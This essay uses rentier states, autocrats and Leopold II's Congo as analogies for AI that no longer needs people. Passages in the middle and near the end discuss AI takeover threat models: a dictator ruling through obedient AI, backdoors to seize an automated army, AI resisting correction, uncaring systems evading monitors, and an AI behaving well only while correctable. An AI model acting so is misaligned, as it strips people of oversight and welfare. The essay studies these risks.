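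Eibl and Hertog think fear of revolution explains the difference. Oman faced a revolutionary movement in the 1960s and 1970s, and they argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Welfare can draw support away from such a movement, and oil money lets a ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics. A poorer ruler facing the same threat often has to choose, and is more likely to choose soldiers. A plot within the elite doesn't have this effect, because the ruler can buy off the plotters individually. A separatist revolt doesn't either, because welfare seldom satisfies people who want their own country.

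They then tested the idea on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states that faced no threat, and inequality in health care and education fell. The results for primary schools were mixed. Such threats had no such effect in countries without oil. Oil-rich rulers who gave generously still needed their subjects' acquiescence, though not their work.

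Most earlier studies found that resource wealth made health and education worse. Eibl and Hertog explain that this finding may be misleading because the studies usually compared countries with the same GDP per person. Oil raises GDP, so these studies were comparing a country that had recently struck oil with one that had grown equally rich by other means and had probably built up its schools and hospitals as it grew. A fairer comparison would be with the same country without its oil, which would likely be much poorer. The few studies that controlled only for conditions before the oil tended to find that resource wealth helped.

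### Who does well in the Gulf

Some writers on AI use rentier states as a warning and overstate how badly these states treat their citizens. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserts that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty." That may fit Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s, but it's wrong about the other two. *Poverty in the GCC countries 2010–2021*, a study by the United Nations commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), reports that 13.6 percent of Saudi nationals were poor in 2021, down from 18.2 percent in 2010. The rate was about 10 percent in Oman, 7.5 percent in Bahrain, and below 2 percent in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

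The poverty in these figures is also not necessarily extreme. OGN News reported that the poverty lines ranged from about $4.60 per person per day in Oman to $14.70 in Qatar, and that analysts considered the numbers disputable, partly because Gulf governments give citizens so many benefits. Different poverty lines would change the rates, but they would be unlikely to raise Oman's from one in ten to more than half.

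These rates leave out foreigners, who outnumber citizens in Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the Emirates and do much of the building, cleaning and domestic work. ESCWA's *SDG 1* (2020) notes that most Gulf states have no official poverty rate, although observers find poverty there, particularly among non-nationals. Under the *kafala* system, which several Gulf states have loosened, a migrant needs an employer's sponsorship to stay, so a worker who complains risks losing both the job and the right to live there.

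Gulf rulers therefore look after their citizens, whose work they could largely do without, and are harsher to the migrants who keep the economy running. Olson's argument seems to predict the reverse. The likely reason is that the rulers need migrant labour but hardly need any particular migrant. If a labourer falls ill, his employer can hire another from abroad, whom some other country has already paid to raise and school. Olson's rancher, by contrast, waters his cattle because he would bear the cost of losing them. Citizens are harder to replace or send away, and they could join a revolt.

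### States that stop needing their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could make most governments less dependent on their people, as oil did for a few. They think governments serve people's interests partly because of elections, but perhaps more because governments need people's work and cooperation. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs police who will carry out its orders.

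Each of these needs could shrink as AI improves. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, governments will depend on the profits they generate and have less reason to care whether citizens are skilled or healthy. If AI runs the police and the army, fewer humans will be in a position to refuse an order, and surveillance could help rulers stop a protest before it forms. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, people may no longer be able to follow the rules they live under. All of this could happen without an AI seizing power. Governments might hand over one task at a time because rival states are doing so or because machines cost less than clerks. Rulers might also like that AI officials, if successfully controlled, don't build power bases of their own.

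In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people enjoy good services and low crime and still vote, but their votes change little. In the more severe one, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

Their comparison with rentier states supports only part of this. The Gulf shows that a government can spend a great deal on its citizens without needing their work. But if Eibl and Hertog are right that fear of revolt drives this spending, the Gulf offers little reassurance, because AI could remove that fear too. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes this point about Oman. They expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every serious threat to a regime, and cheap armed drones to defeat any uprising that begins. They add that a government can always go back to repressing people it has bought off.

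Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last, partly because cutting them would give the opposition a cause. That is a good reason to expect Omani clinics to stay open, but it wouldn't restrain a government that no opposition could hurt. Norway is a more hopeful precedent. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the country has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its politicians still needed votes afterwards.

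*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a dictator could also do without most of his winning coalition if AI systems that obeyed only him ran the administration and the armed forces. Human loyalty wavers, but a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. By the formula in the earlier numerical example, a ruler who needed only one supporter would buy just a hundredth of a unit of public goods.

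A human dictator would probably still depend on some people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could take over an automated army through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor, or instructions that an insider had slipped in. The dictator would worry less about generals and more about engineers. He might pay the engineers very well, but he wouldn't need to pay anyone else. An AI that ruled by itself and could maintain its own hardware might not even need the engineers.

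### Mohseni's bargaining model

Between needing people's work and not needing it at all, there are many degrees. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models them as a bargain between humanity and an AI over a fixed stock of resources. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other. The model has four main quantities:

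- The human share, x, is the fraction of all resources that people get. The AI gets the rest.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it loses nothing by their absence.
- Alignment, α, is the weight that the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1. The remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.
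- The pre-AI baseline is how well off people were when they had all the resources but no AI.

In Mohseni's calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, s and x are both 1, so welfare is about 0.63. If AI raises s, people can hold fewer resources and keep the same welfare, as long as s times x is still 1.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. Suppose also that the AI cares nothing for people (α = 0) and that a tenth is enough to keep them working. If the AI refuses to deal with people, it keeps all the resources but produces only a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives them a share x, it produces at full efficiency with the remaining 1 − x. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. Since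 people need at least 0.1, a deal can leave both sides better off only if θ is below 0.9.

At θ = 0.8, for instance, the AI would give people up to 20 percent of resources, and any share between 10 and 20 percent would benefit both sides. At θ = 0.95 it would give at most 5 percent, leaving people with a welfare of 0.39, below the 0.63 they started with. If AI had only doubled the productivity of resources, people would need half of them to be as well off as before, and no share would benefit both sides once θ reached 0.5.

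The AI's capability, meaning how much it produces per unit of resources, does not appear in this condition. A more capable AI gains more from trading with people, but it also gains more from keeping everything, and the two effects cancel. Capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that more capable AI will also be more independent. If new kinds of work that only people can do kept appearing, θ might never get close to 1.

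An AI that depends on people may still not treat them well. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would have if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the other party arrived. Suppose the AI can produce nothing alone, a share of 5 percent is enough to keep people working, and people would lose half of their former welfare if the talks failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would then give them 5 percent, and they would be worse off than before AI, even though it needs them. Mohseni also shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Migrant labourers in the Gulf are in a similar position. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of computer chips, could do well for far longer than everybody else.

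People have a second source of leverage if they can hurt the AI. The revolutionaries gave ordinary Omanis similar leverage. In the tenfold case, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of a fully independent AI's potential output before it would pay them enough to keep them as well off as before. But as the AI grows more productive, the same damage destroys a smaller share of its output, so this leverage also fades unless people's ability to do damage grows equally fast.

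### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they avoid becoming worse off only if it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it must care, using α for the weight it puts on human welfare and 1 − α for the weight it puts on its own. An AI with all the bargaining power will give people a little more as long as their weighted gain exceeds its weighted loss. In the tenfold case, α must be at least 0.73 if the AI's output is 10 per unit of resources, 0.96 if it is 100, and above 0.99 if it is 1,000. Mohseni cautions that these figures depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability rises.

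That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with the value people would get from that unit. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if the productivity of resources in human hands rises as fast as the AI's, the required weight stops rising. In the example, it would stay at 0.73 however capable the AI became. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking what people already have could leave them alone, and they would keep their old standard of living.

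The premise may be more plausible for an AI with a dictator's motives than for one that wants a fixed number of something. Olson observed that a ruler can always want a larger army or empire, so his consumption is not limited by how much he can eat or wear. But many people eventually feel they have enough, and an AI that resembled them might too.

Two of Mohseni's conclusions hold even without the premise. An independent AI that doesn't care about people still has no reason to give them anything. People who value both material comfort and the power to correct the AI still need it to care about them to some extent, because an AI that values its own goal has a reason to resist correction.

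An AI's care for people would also have to last. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose caring systems give people 10 percent of what they have, while uncaring ones give nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate a tenth of the resources of each one caught, an uncaring system loses 5 percent on average. Caring systems give away twice that, so the uncaring ones spread. This threat is smaller if a single AI rules with no competitors.

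### A ruler who depends on nobody

Olson's theory and selectorate theory both explain how a ruler treats people by what he needs from them, so neither can predict what he will do when he needs nothing. If machines do all the useful work, spending on people brings him no return at any tax rate. If machines also guard and govern the country, he has no supporters to pay, his whole budget becomes surplus, and how people fare depends only on his motives.

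A ruler who needs nothing from people no longer has the reason that led even callous rulers to keep most of their subjects alive. That doesn't mean he would be cruel, since, as some writers on AI point out, he also has less reason to threaten or exploit them.

The horse is a rough precedent. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Americans now keep horses largely for riding, racing and showing. Some live very comfortably, but how well a horse lives depends on what its owner enjoys and can afford.

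A ruler's motives would be hard to discover in advance. An AI that still needed people might treat them well out of kindness or because it was useful, and its conduct would look much the same either way. It could promise to go on treating them well, but Mohseni points out that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. If people doubted the promise, they might stop the AI's development while they still could, even if a reliable promise would have left both sides better off.

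## How have absolute monarchs and dictators treated their subjects?

When a ruler needs little from people, incentives no longer predict how he will treat them, so we have to look at what rulers did. Every ruler needed something from people, but many could treat at least some of their subjects almost however they liked. They killed some on purpose, worked and taxed others for their own gain, and let others die through carelessness or error. Estimates of how many people died under a given ruler often differ by a factor of three or more, and it is even harder to tell how many of those deaths he wanted.

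### Killing by governments

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel spent years counting the people whom governments killed in the twentieth century. He called such killing democide, the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents following government policy. It includes genocide, executions without trial, deliberate famines, and working prisoners to death without caring whether they live. It excludes soldiers who die in battle.

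*The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces a list from Rummel's 1994 book *Death by Government*. Joseph Stalin comes first, with over 42 million deaths, followed by Mao Zedong with nearly 38 million and Adolf Hitler with nearly 21 million. Pol Pot, who ruled Cambodia for less than four years, is listed with over 2 million.

Rummel later raised his total for the century by about half, from 174 million to 262 million. His website, the University of Hawaii's *20th Century Democide*, gives two reasons. He had counted none of the deaths in Mao's famine of 1958–62 as democide, but now counted 38 million because he had come to believe that Mao's government intended them. He also added 50 million deaths in European colonies, where he had previously counted 870,000. Rummel (2005) explained in an email that a study of the Congo under King Leopold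 II had prompted the colonial revision.

Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, objects that Rummel almost always chose figures near the highest guesses. For Cambodia between 1967 and 1987, he counted about 3.2 million democide deaths. Harff lowered her own estimate of the number killed under Pol Pot from 1.9 to 3 million to about 1.2 or 1.3 million after reading a demographic study by the CIA. The gap is wider for Stalin. Historians who worked in the Soviet archives after they opened in the 1990s mostly estimate between about 6 and 20 million deaths, depending largely on how many famine deaths they include. But Harff also defends Rummel. She thinks nobody can produce fully reliable figures for the whole world, because killers seldom keep honest counts, and he did report ranges in his detailed work. Even the low estimates add up to tens of millions of deaths.

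Harff disagrees more sharply with Rummel's explanation that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely." Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka had an elected government in 1989–90, when its military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while putting down a rebellion. Harff considers a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass killing. In her view, the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to remake society to fit an ideology. Her research also finds a higher risk where an ethnic minority rules a majority. Other studies she cites find mass killing most likely just after an abrupt change of power, or in civil wars where rebels seriously threaten the regime.

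If Harff is right, we could judge the danger from an unchecked AI better by asking what it wanted to change about people than by asking how powerful it was.

### One-man rule and repression

In a personalist autocracy, one person or a tiny circle decides everything, while in an institutionalized autocracy, a party, army command or legislature limits the leader. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) measured personalism by degrees, so it could detect a leader gaining power within a regime that outwardly stayed the same. It found that repression increases as power becomes more personal.

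Personalist regimes may not always be the more repressive kind. A dictator with plenty of money may buy off his critics instead of jailing them. Repression on the largest scale also takes organisation, which personalist rulers often lack because they weaken any party or army that could replace them. Stalin and Mao dominated their parties, but they still needed party officials in every district to seize grain and draw up lists of enemies. So concentrating power in one person probably makes arrests and torture more common, but this is only weak evidence that it leads to the killing of millions. A person who ruled through obedient AI systems would not face this limit, because the systems could supply the organisation without becoming rivals.

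### Princes and towns

Most absolute rulers were far more interested in taking their subjects' money than in killing them. Montesquieu and Adam Smith both thought this was enough to hold a country back, since merchants invest less where a prince can seize what they earn. De Long and Shleifer (1993), in *Princes and Merchants*, tested the idea on western Europe between 1050 and 1800. Because few other economic statistics exist for those centuries, they used the size of cities, which lived mainly by trade, as a sign of prosperity. They classed a region as absolutist in a given period if its prince treated the law as a tool for controlling others and not as a limit on himself.

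They found that, on average, the number of people living in cities of at least 30,000 grew by 120,000 more per century in a region without an absolutist prince than in a region with one. The estimate ranges from 41,000 to 178,000, depending on the method and on which of two sets of city data is used. The higher figures come from calculations that allow for lasting differences between regions, such as good harbours, and the lowest is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out England, which boomed after it became a constitutional monarchy, cuts one of the main estimates by almost 30 percent. France doesn't fit the pattern, since its cities grew faster under the absolutist Bourbons than before them.

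Some of these missing city dwellers may have stayed on farms, and others moved to freer places. Between 1570 and 1620, a substantial part of Antwerp's population fled to Amsterdam to escape Spanish taxes and the Inquisition. If moves like this account for most of the difference, absolutism shifted prosperity around Europe more than it destroyed it.

Olson's stationary bandit would tax moderately if he expected his family to rule for generations, but De Long and Shleifer doubt that many princes could expect this. The succession went badly wrong for 18 of the 31 people who ruled England between 1066 and 1702. The throne had only a 22 percent chance of passing peacefully to a monarch's legitimate grandson or an equivalent heir. A king who wasn't sure that his son would reign had little reason to tax merchants moderately for his grandson's benefit.

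De Long and Shleifer attribute the faster growth of freer regions mainly to lower taxes, which is the weakest part of their account. Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* points out that Florence, a republic of merchants, taxed much more heavily than feudal states did. It also describes a study by the political scientist David Stasavage, which found that self-governing cities grew faster than other cities for their first 200 years of independence and more slowly after that. In a passage that the economist Chris Blattman quotes, Stasavage concludes that the institutions that first encouraged growth eventually caused stagnation. A likely reason is that the merchants in charge kept newcomers out to protect their own businesses, which shows that a ruling group could hold people back even without a prince.

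### Serfdom

The merchants of Antwerp could leave, but in the seventeenth century Russian law bound peasants to their landlords' estates. A landlord could demand a yearly payment or labour, often for three days a week or more. He could also flog his serfs and sell them, and from 1760 he could have them sent to Siberia. In 1767 Catherine the Great made it a crime for serfs to petition her against their owners. In the late 1850s there were about 23 million privately owned serfs, more than a third of the population. This figure is more reliable than those for massacres, because the state counted serfs in order to tax them.

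The tsars depended on noble landowners to run the countryside and officer the army. In the terms of selectorate theory, control over serfs was a private good that the tsar gave to these supporters. The tsars also needed the serfs, who paid taxes and served in the army, but this gave the serfs little protection when they could neither leave nor complain. They had no vote on serfdom or on the terms of its abolition, which Tsar Alexander II decreed in 1861 after Russia had lost the Crimean War. He charged them for their land in instalments over 49 years.

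### Famine under Mao

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. His government merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of farm workers to smelt iron and dig reservoirs. Local officials, under pressure to show success, reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. Historians infer the toll from incomplete population records, and they disagree about how many people would have died anyway.

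False reports hid the shortage, which explains part of the disaster, but Mao was partly responsible for them. In 1959 he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign, and after that few officials dared to report the truth. Indifference explains another part, since China went on exporting grain after news of starvation had reached Beijing. Some of the killing was plainly deliberate. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that 45 million people died, which is among the highest totals, and that at least 2.5 million of them, or about one in eighteen, died by torture, beating or summary execution.

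So most of the victims starved in a famine that nobody seems to have intended, and how we classify their deaths depends largely on when Mao learned of it and how much he cared. This is why Rummel could move 38 million deaths from one category to another without changing the estimated toll. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, thinks Mao wanted to improve the lives of the poor. If he did, one of the deadliest events of the century began as an attempt to help them by a ruler whom nobody could safely correct.

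### Famine in India and decay in Zaire

The British government of India answered to Parliament in London, not to Indians, so its subjects had little more control over it than they would have had over an absolute monarch. During the famine of 1876–78, which killed roughly 5 to 10 million people, officials let merchants keep exporting grain because they believed in free trade, and they cut rations on relief works to save money. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed another two to three million. In both famines, the government neglected its subjects but did not set out to starve them.

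The economist Amartya Sen observed that India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. He credits elections and a free press. Newspapers alert the government early when people are going hungry, and voters can punish it for doing nothing.

The claim that independence ended India's famines needs some qualification. British India had already gone more than three decades without a major famine before 1943, after the government built railways and adopted rules for famine relief. Elections also did much less about everyday hunger and disease, which, unlike famine, don't usually make the news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in the Great Leap famine.

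Zaire, as the Congo was called for most of Mobutu Sese Seko's rule from 1965 to 1997, decayed in this quieter way. Mobutu received large amounts of foreign aid, especially from the United States and Belgium. According to Bueno de Mesquita, he apparently stole so much of it that people coined the word "kleptocracy" for his style of rule. Income per person stayed well below the African average. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* reports that his government invested only 1.5 percent of its budget in Equateur, even though it was his home region.

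Nobody knows how many deaths resulted from the loss of money for clinics and roads. Mobutu also tyrannized his opponents, and Amnesty International reports suggest there was more torture in Zaire than in most of Africa. Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of murders, but this figure deserves little weight because he bases it on a ranking from a secondary source and doesn't break it down.

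### One king, two countries

King Leopold II, whom selectorate theorists use as their main illustration, comes closer than any of these rulers to a controlled experiment.

In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitutional monarchy in 1865 and used his powers to the full, twice removing cabinets whose policies he disliked. He openly regretted that the constitution limited him. Bueno de Mesquita nevertheless calls him an excellent leader of Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme to build roads and railways and relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

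This account is probably too generous. Bueno de Mesquita also credits Leopold with compulsory primary schooling, which Belgium introduced only in 1914, five years after his death. The laws needed parliament's approval as well as the king's, so they are better evidence of what the Belgian system produced than of what Leopold wanted. It is also unclear whether the reforms came from a need for votes. At the start of his reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, few of them workers. Strikes and riots had spread through the industrial south in 1886, so fear of unrest may be a better explanation for the help workers received than their place in any winning coalition.

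Leopold acquired the Congo in 1885 by persuading other European governments that he would end the slave trade there and allow free commerce. He never visited it. The colony was expensive to run, and in 1891 and 1892 he declared its land and raw materials to be state property. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in Congolese forests. He leased large areas to private companies and, according to Lowes and Montero, held majority stakes in the two biggest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise.

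A company agent counted the men in each village and required each to bring in about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The agents earned more when they collected more rubber. As the vines ran out, men in one area spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest. Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed men watched the surrounding villages. The companies recruited most of these men from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence on people they didn't know. If a man brought in too little rubber, the sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. To stop soldiers from wasting ammunition, their superiors demanded a human hand for every bullet used. In July 1902, company men around a single post imprisoned 44 village chiefs.

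The colonial government passed some reforms, including a 1903 law that limited forced labour to 40 hours a month. But Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, found that the government gave officials inadequate means to enforce the limit and made clear that revenue should keep rising.

Leopold's profits depended on Congolese labour, so Olson's theory might lead us to expect him to look after his workers. One reason he didn't may be that the people who ran the system had no stake in its future. An agent on commission gained from this year's rubber, even if his methods emptied the village or killed the vines. Leopold was a stationary bandit in Olson's sense, because he owned the country, but his agents acted like roving bandits. By 1905 the rubber in the upper Congo basin was nearly exhausted.

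### How many people died in the Congo

Nobody took a reliable census of the Congo before or during Leopold's rule. In a post hosted by the University of Hawaii (2001), Rummel admitted that he had a low figure of 25,000 for deaths there. He compared it with British consul Roger Casement's 1904 estimate of up to 3 million deaths since 1888. He also cited an encyclopaedia's estimate that the population fell from 20 or 30 million to 8 million.

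The most often quoted figure is 10 million, but writers use it for different things. Lowes and Montero give it as an estimate of everyone who died between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. That period begins five years before Leopold's rule and ends twelve years after it. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as 10 million people may have been killed to make Leopold and his associates rich. A fall in population is a different measure, because it also includes people who moved away and children who were never born. The later evidence is slanted too, since Sanderson (2022), in *The Belgian Congo between myth and reality*, found that a fear of depopulation ran through Belgian colonial writing on the subject.

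Roes describes a long dispute between historians who accept a toll in the millions and others who think the data too poor to support any total. The sceptics point out that sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people. But Roes argues we can't treat disease as a separate cause. Men who spent their days gathering rubber could not tend their fields, soldiers burned crops, and hungry, exhausted people were more likely to fall ill. He compares this with the wars in the same country since 1996, where violence directly caused only 0.4 percent of the 5.4 million deaths that one study attributed to the wars.

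*The Crime of the Congo* (2023) reports that historians also still disagree about whether this was genocide. Leopold wanted rubber and needed people to collect it, so he probably did not intend to exterminate them. He was still a tyrant, because his regime forced people to work by flogging, taking hostages and killing. The deaths from hunger and disease are closer to neglect, although the forced labour that led to many of them was deliberate.

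### What Leopold's case can tell us

Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold's rule in the Congo was closer to the real Leopold than his rule in Belgium, because in the Congo he could choose how to rule. Whether or not he is right, Leopold's conduct in Belgium, where other people could stop him, was a poor guide to what he would do where they couldn't. Someone who had studied only his Belgian record would probably have predicted a paternal ruler who built railways and protected children. The same problem could arise with an AI that people had observed only while they could still correct it.

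The ruler is the same in both halves of this comparison, but almost everything else differs. The Congolese were Africans under a European regime whose courts treated violence against them leniently. The king lived thousands of kilometres away and never saw them, and their land held a resource whose price was soaring. Companies and armed auxiliaries stood between him and them. Roes thinks historians have concentrated too much on Leopold's character. He points out that slave and ivory traders had already made much of the region violent, and that the new state was too poor to supply its soldiers, who lived by plunder. We can't tell from Mobutu's record in the same country whether Leopold's system would have been as deadly without racism.

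Abuses in the Congo continued after Leopold gave up the colony in 1908, even though its new government answered to the Belgian parliament. Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber* studies one district, Aruwimi, in the following years. In April 1910 its commissioner led an operation against villages that refused to collect rubber and massacred a reported 167 men, women and children. Three days after the operation ended, Belgium's new king gave a speech about how his country now colonised in a more dignified way. Forced labour continued despite an official ban. Van Oost and Henriet also describe similar abuses in the neighbouring French colony, although France was a republic.

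Bueno de Mesquita maintains that no other European colony had atrocities on the scale of Leopold's, and conditions did eventually improve. But a ruler's need for many supporters at home seems to have done little, at least at first, for people who were not among those supporters. Belgian voters could get better roads and schools without any Congolese village getting either, because public goods reach everyone only within the area where a government provides them.

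To separate the effects of the concession companies from those of the rest of Leopold's rule, Lowes and Montero used surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people on either side of the concession boundaries. Europeans knew little of the interior in 1892, so the contracts for Abir and Anversoise set those boundaries along the edges of river basins. Villages just inside had much the same land, climate and customs as villages just outside, and Leopold was sovereign over both. A century after the concessions, which had lasted only 14 years, people inside the former boundaries had less schooling, less wealth and worse health than those outside.

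They then questioned 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old boundary, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools and to settle disputes. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas, and compliant families may have kept the office ever since. People from these villages were also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned to rely on each other when their chiefs did not help them.

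Leopold ruled both sides of the line, so his character cannot explain the difference between them. The difference came from how he had handed power to others. The study can't separate the effects of the companies' violence from those of their takeover of local government, and it doesn't measure how much harm Leopold's rule did on both sides.

### Which rulers the record remembers

We know about Leopold's rule in the Congo despite his efforts to hide it. According to Understanding Slavery's *Colonisation and changes to Africa*, his staff in Brussels spent eight days in 1908 burning the Congo state's archives. After his death, Belgium celebrated him as a generous visionary, and Roes notes that the surviving colonial archives stayed closed until the 1980s. When they opened, angry historians recast him as a villain but still centred their accounts on him. Campaigners abroad had long done the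 same. Their photographs of mutilated people won public support, while starvation and sexual violence received less attention.

We often know how a long-dead king treated his subjects only from a courtier who praised him or an enemy who condemned him, and the further back we go, the less we can check. The Roman historian Tacitus complained that writers had lied about the emperors from Tiberius to Nero, out of fear during their reigns and out of hatred after their deaths.

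Vivid cruelty is also more likely to be remembered than dullness or neglect. Rummel's list consists of the worst killers, so we can't use it to estimate what share of unchecked rulers became killers. We would also need to count every forgettable autocrat who killed few people or none. Neglect leaves even fewer traces than killing. Officials in the Congo called punitive expeditions "walks" and seldom recorded the dead, but missionaries could witness a massacre. Their testimony wouldn't include a child who died because nobody built a clinic. A sample of famous rulers therefore probably contains too many tyrants and too few neglectful rulers.

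It will also include hardly anyone whose power was truly unchecked. Mobutu needed his soldiers and foreign donors, and more than half of England's monarchs could not count on a peaceful succession. Leopold answered to almost nobody in the Congo for more than twenty years, until foreign protests and the Belgian parliament forced him to give it up.

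## How common are autocrats who rule well, and how long does it last?

A list of famous successes can mislead readers about absolute rule as badly as a list of notorious killers, which makes it look worse than it usually was. Admirers of strong government tend to name Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Deng Xiaoping of China and, more recently, Paul Kagame of Rwanda. According to the benevolent-autocrat hypothesis, rulers like these achieve more for their people than a democratic leader could, because no parliament or court holds them back. Several researchers have tried to count such rulers, and if they are common, there is some reason to hope that a humanlike AI with unchecked power would be a patron.

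### What it would mean to rule well

Most attempts to count autocrats who rule well measure economic growth, because income figures cover many countries and long periods. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) adopts a definition in which a benevolent autocrat tries to maximise national output and intervenes only where markets fail. Subjects might care less about growth than about their welfare, such as whether their children survive, or their liberty, such as whether they can criticise the ruler without going to prison.

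Economic growth is an imperfect measure of a ruler's kindness. A selfish ruler may want a rich country because he can tax it, and a kind one may fail to produce growth because of bad ideas or bad luck. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) gives three examples of autocrats who seem to have been good for growth whichever data are used: Seretse Khama of Botswana, Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea and Emílio Médici of Brazil. Chun's troops killed well over a hundred people when they crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju in 1980, and Médici's police routinely tortured political prisoners. Khama has a much better reputation, but he won contested elections and was hardly an autocrat.

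The philosopher John Stuart Mill objected even to despots who govern well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a ruler who sees everything and makes no mistakes, with "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people." Mill thought that people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them and care only about their private interests. They would then be unable to resist a worse ruler. He gave Rome as an example, writing that "the despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius."

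Mill argued that if a good despot tried to prevent this by allowing a free press and local self-government, public opinion would sooner or later turn against one of his policies. He would then have to either give way, which would make him a constitutional monarch, or silence his critics.

Mill didn't apply this argument to everyone. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotism over peoples he considered barbarous. His prediction that subjects would become passive also fits some cases badly. South Koreans and Taiwanese who had grown up and gone to school under dictators pushed successfully for democracy in the late 1980s. But those dictators never controlled everything, and Mill's argument may be stronger against a ruler who could.

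Republican philosophers such as Pettit object to domination itself, even if it does the subjects' character no harm. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he still has to watch the master's moods and avoid offending him. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the slave is unfree because punishment is still likely enough to affect what he can do. If the master were certain never to interfere, they argue, his power alone would not make the slave less free. We can't settle this disagreement from history, since no ruler has ever been certain to stay kind. It would matter, though, if people had excellent reason to trust a ruling AI's kindness, because Pettit's view implies that they would still live under a master.

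### Lee Kuan Yew and Joseph II

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Between independence in 1965 and 1990, income per person rose from about $500 a year to about $12,000, not adjusted for inflation. His government moved most of the population into public housing and kept corruption low. It also detained opponents without trial, including Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament, who was held for more than 22 years.

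Lee had a lot of power, but others could check some of it. He had to win elections, even if the rules favoured his party, and foreign companies could move their factories elsewhere. Singaporeans could also appeal to the Privy Council, a court in London. In 1988 its judges sharply criticised the convictions of an opposition politician, J. B. Jeyaretnam, and the following year Lee's government restricted appeals to the council. Lee handed over the premiership to Goh Chok Tong in 1990 and stayed in the cabinet for another two decades.

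Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 to 1790, answered to fewer people and was in more of a hurry. He extended toleration to Protestants and Orthodox Christians, released peasants in several provinces from personal bondage to their lords, relaxed censorship and opened a huge public hospital in Vienna. He also ordered his subjects to save wood by burying their dead from a reusable coffin with a trapdoor, but withdrew the order after an outcry. He refused to be crowned in Hungary because he would have had to swear to respect its constitution.

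Nobles and clergy in several provinces resisted Joseph II. In 1789 rebels drove his army out of most of what is now Belgium, and Hungary came close to revolt. A few weeks before he died, Joseph cancelled nearly all of his Hungarian reforms, but he kept religious toleration and the peasants' release from bondage. His brother Leopold dropped a tax reform that would have helped peasants. Leopold's son Francis, who took over in 1792, expanded the secret police and tightened censorship.

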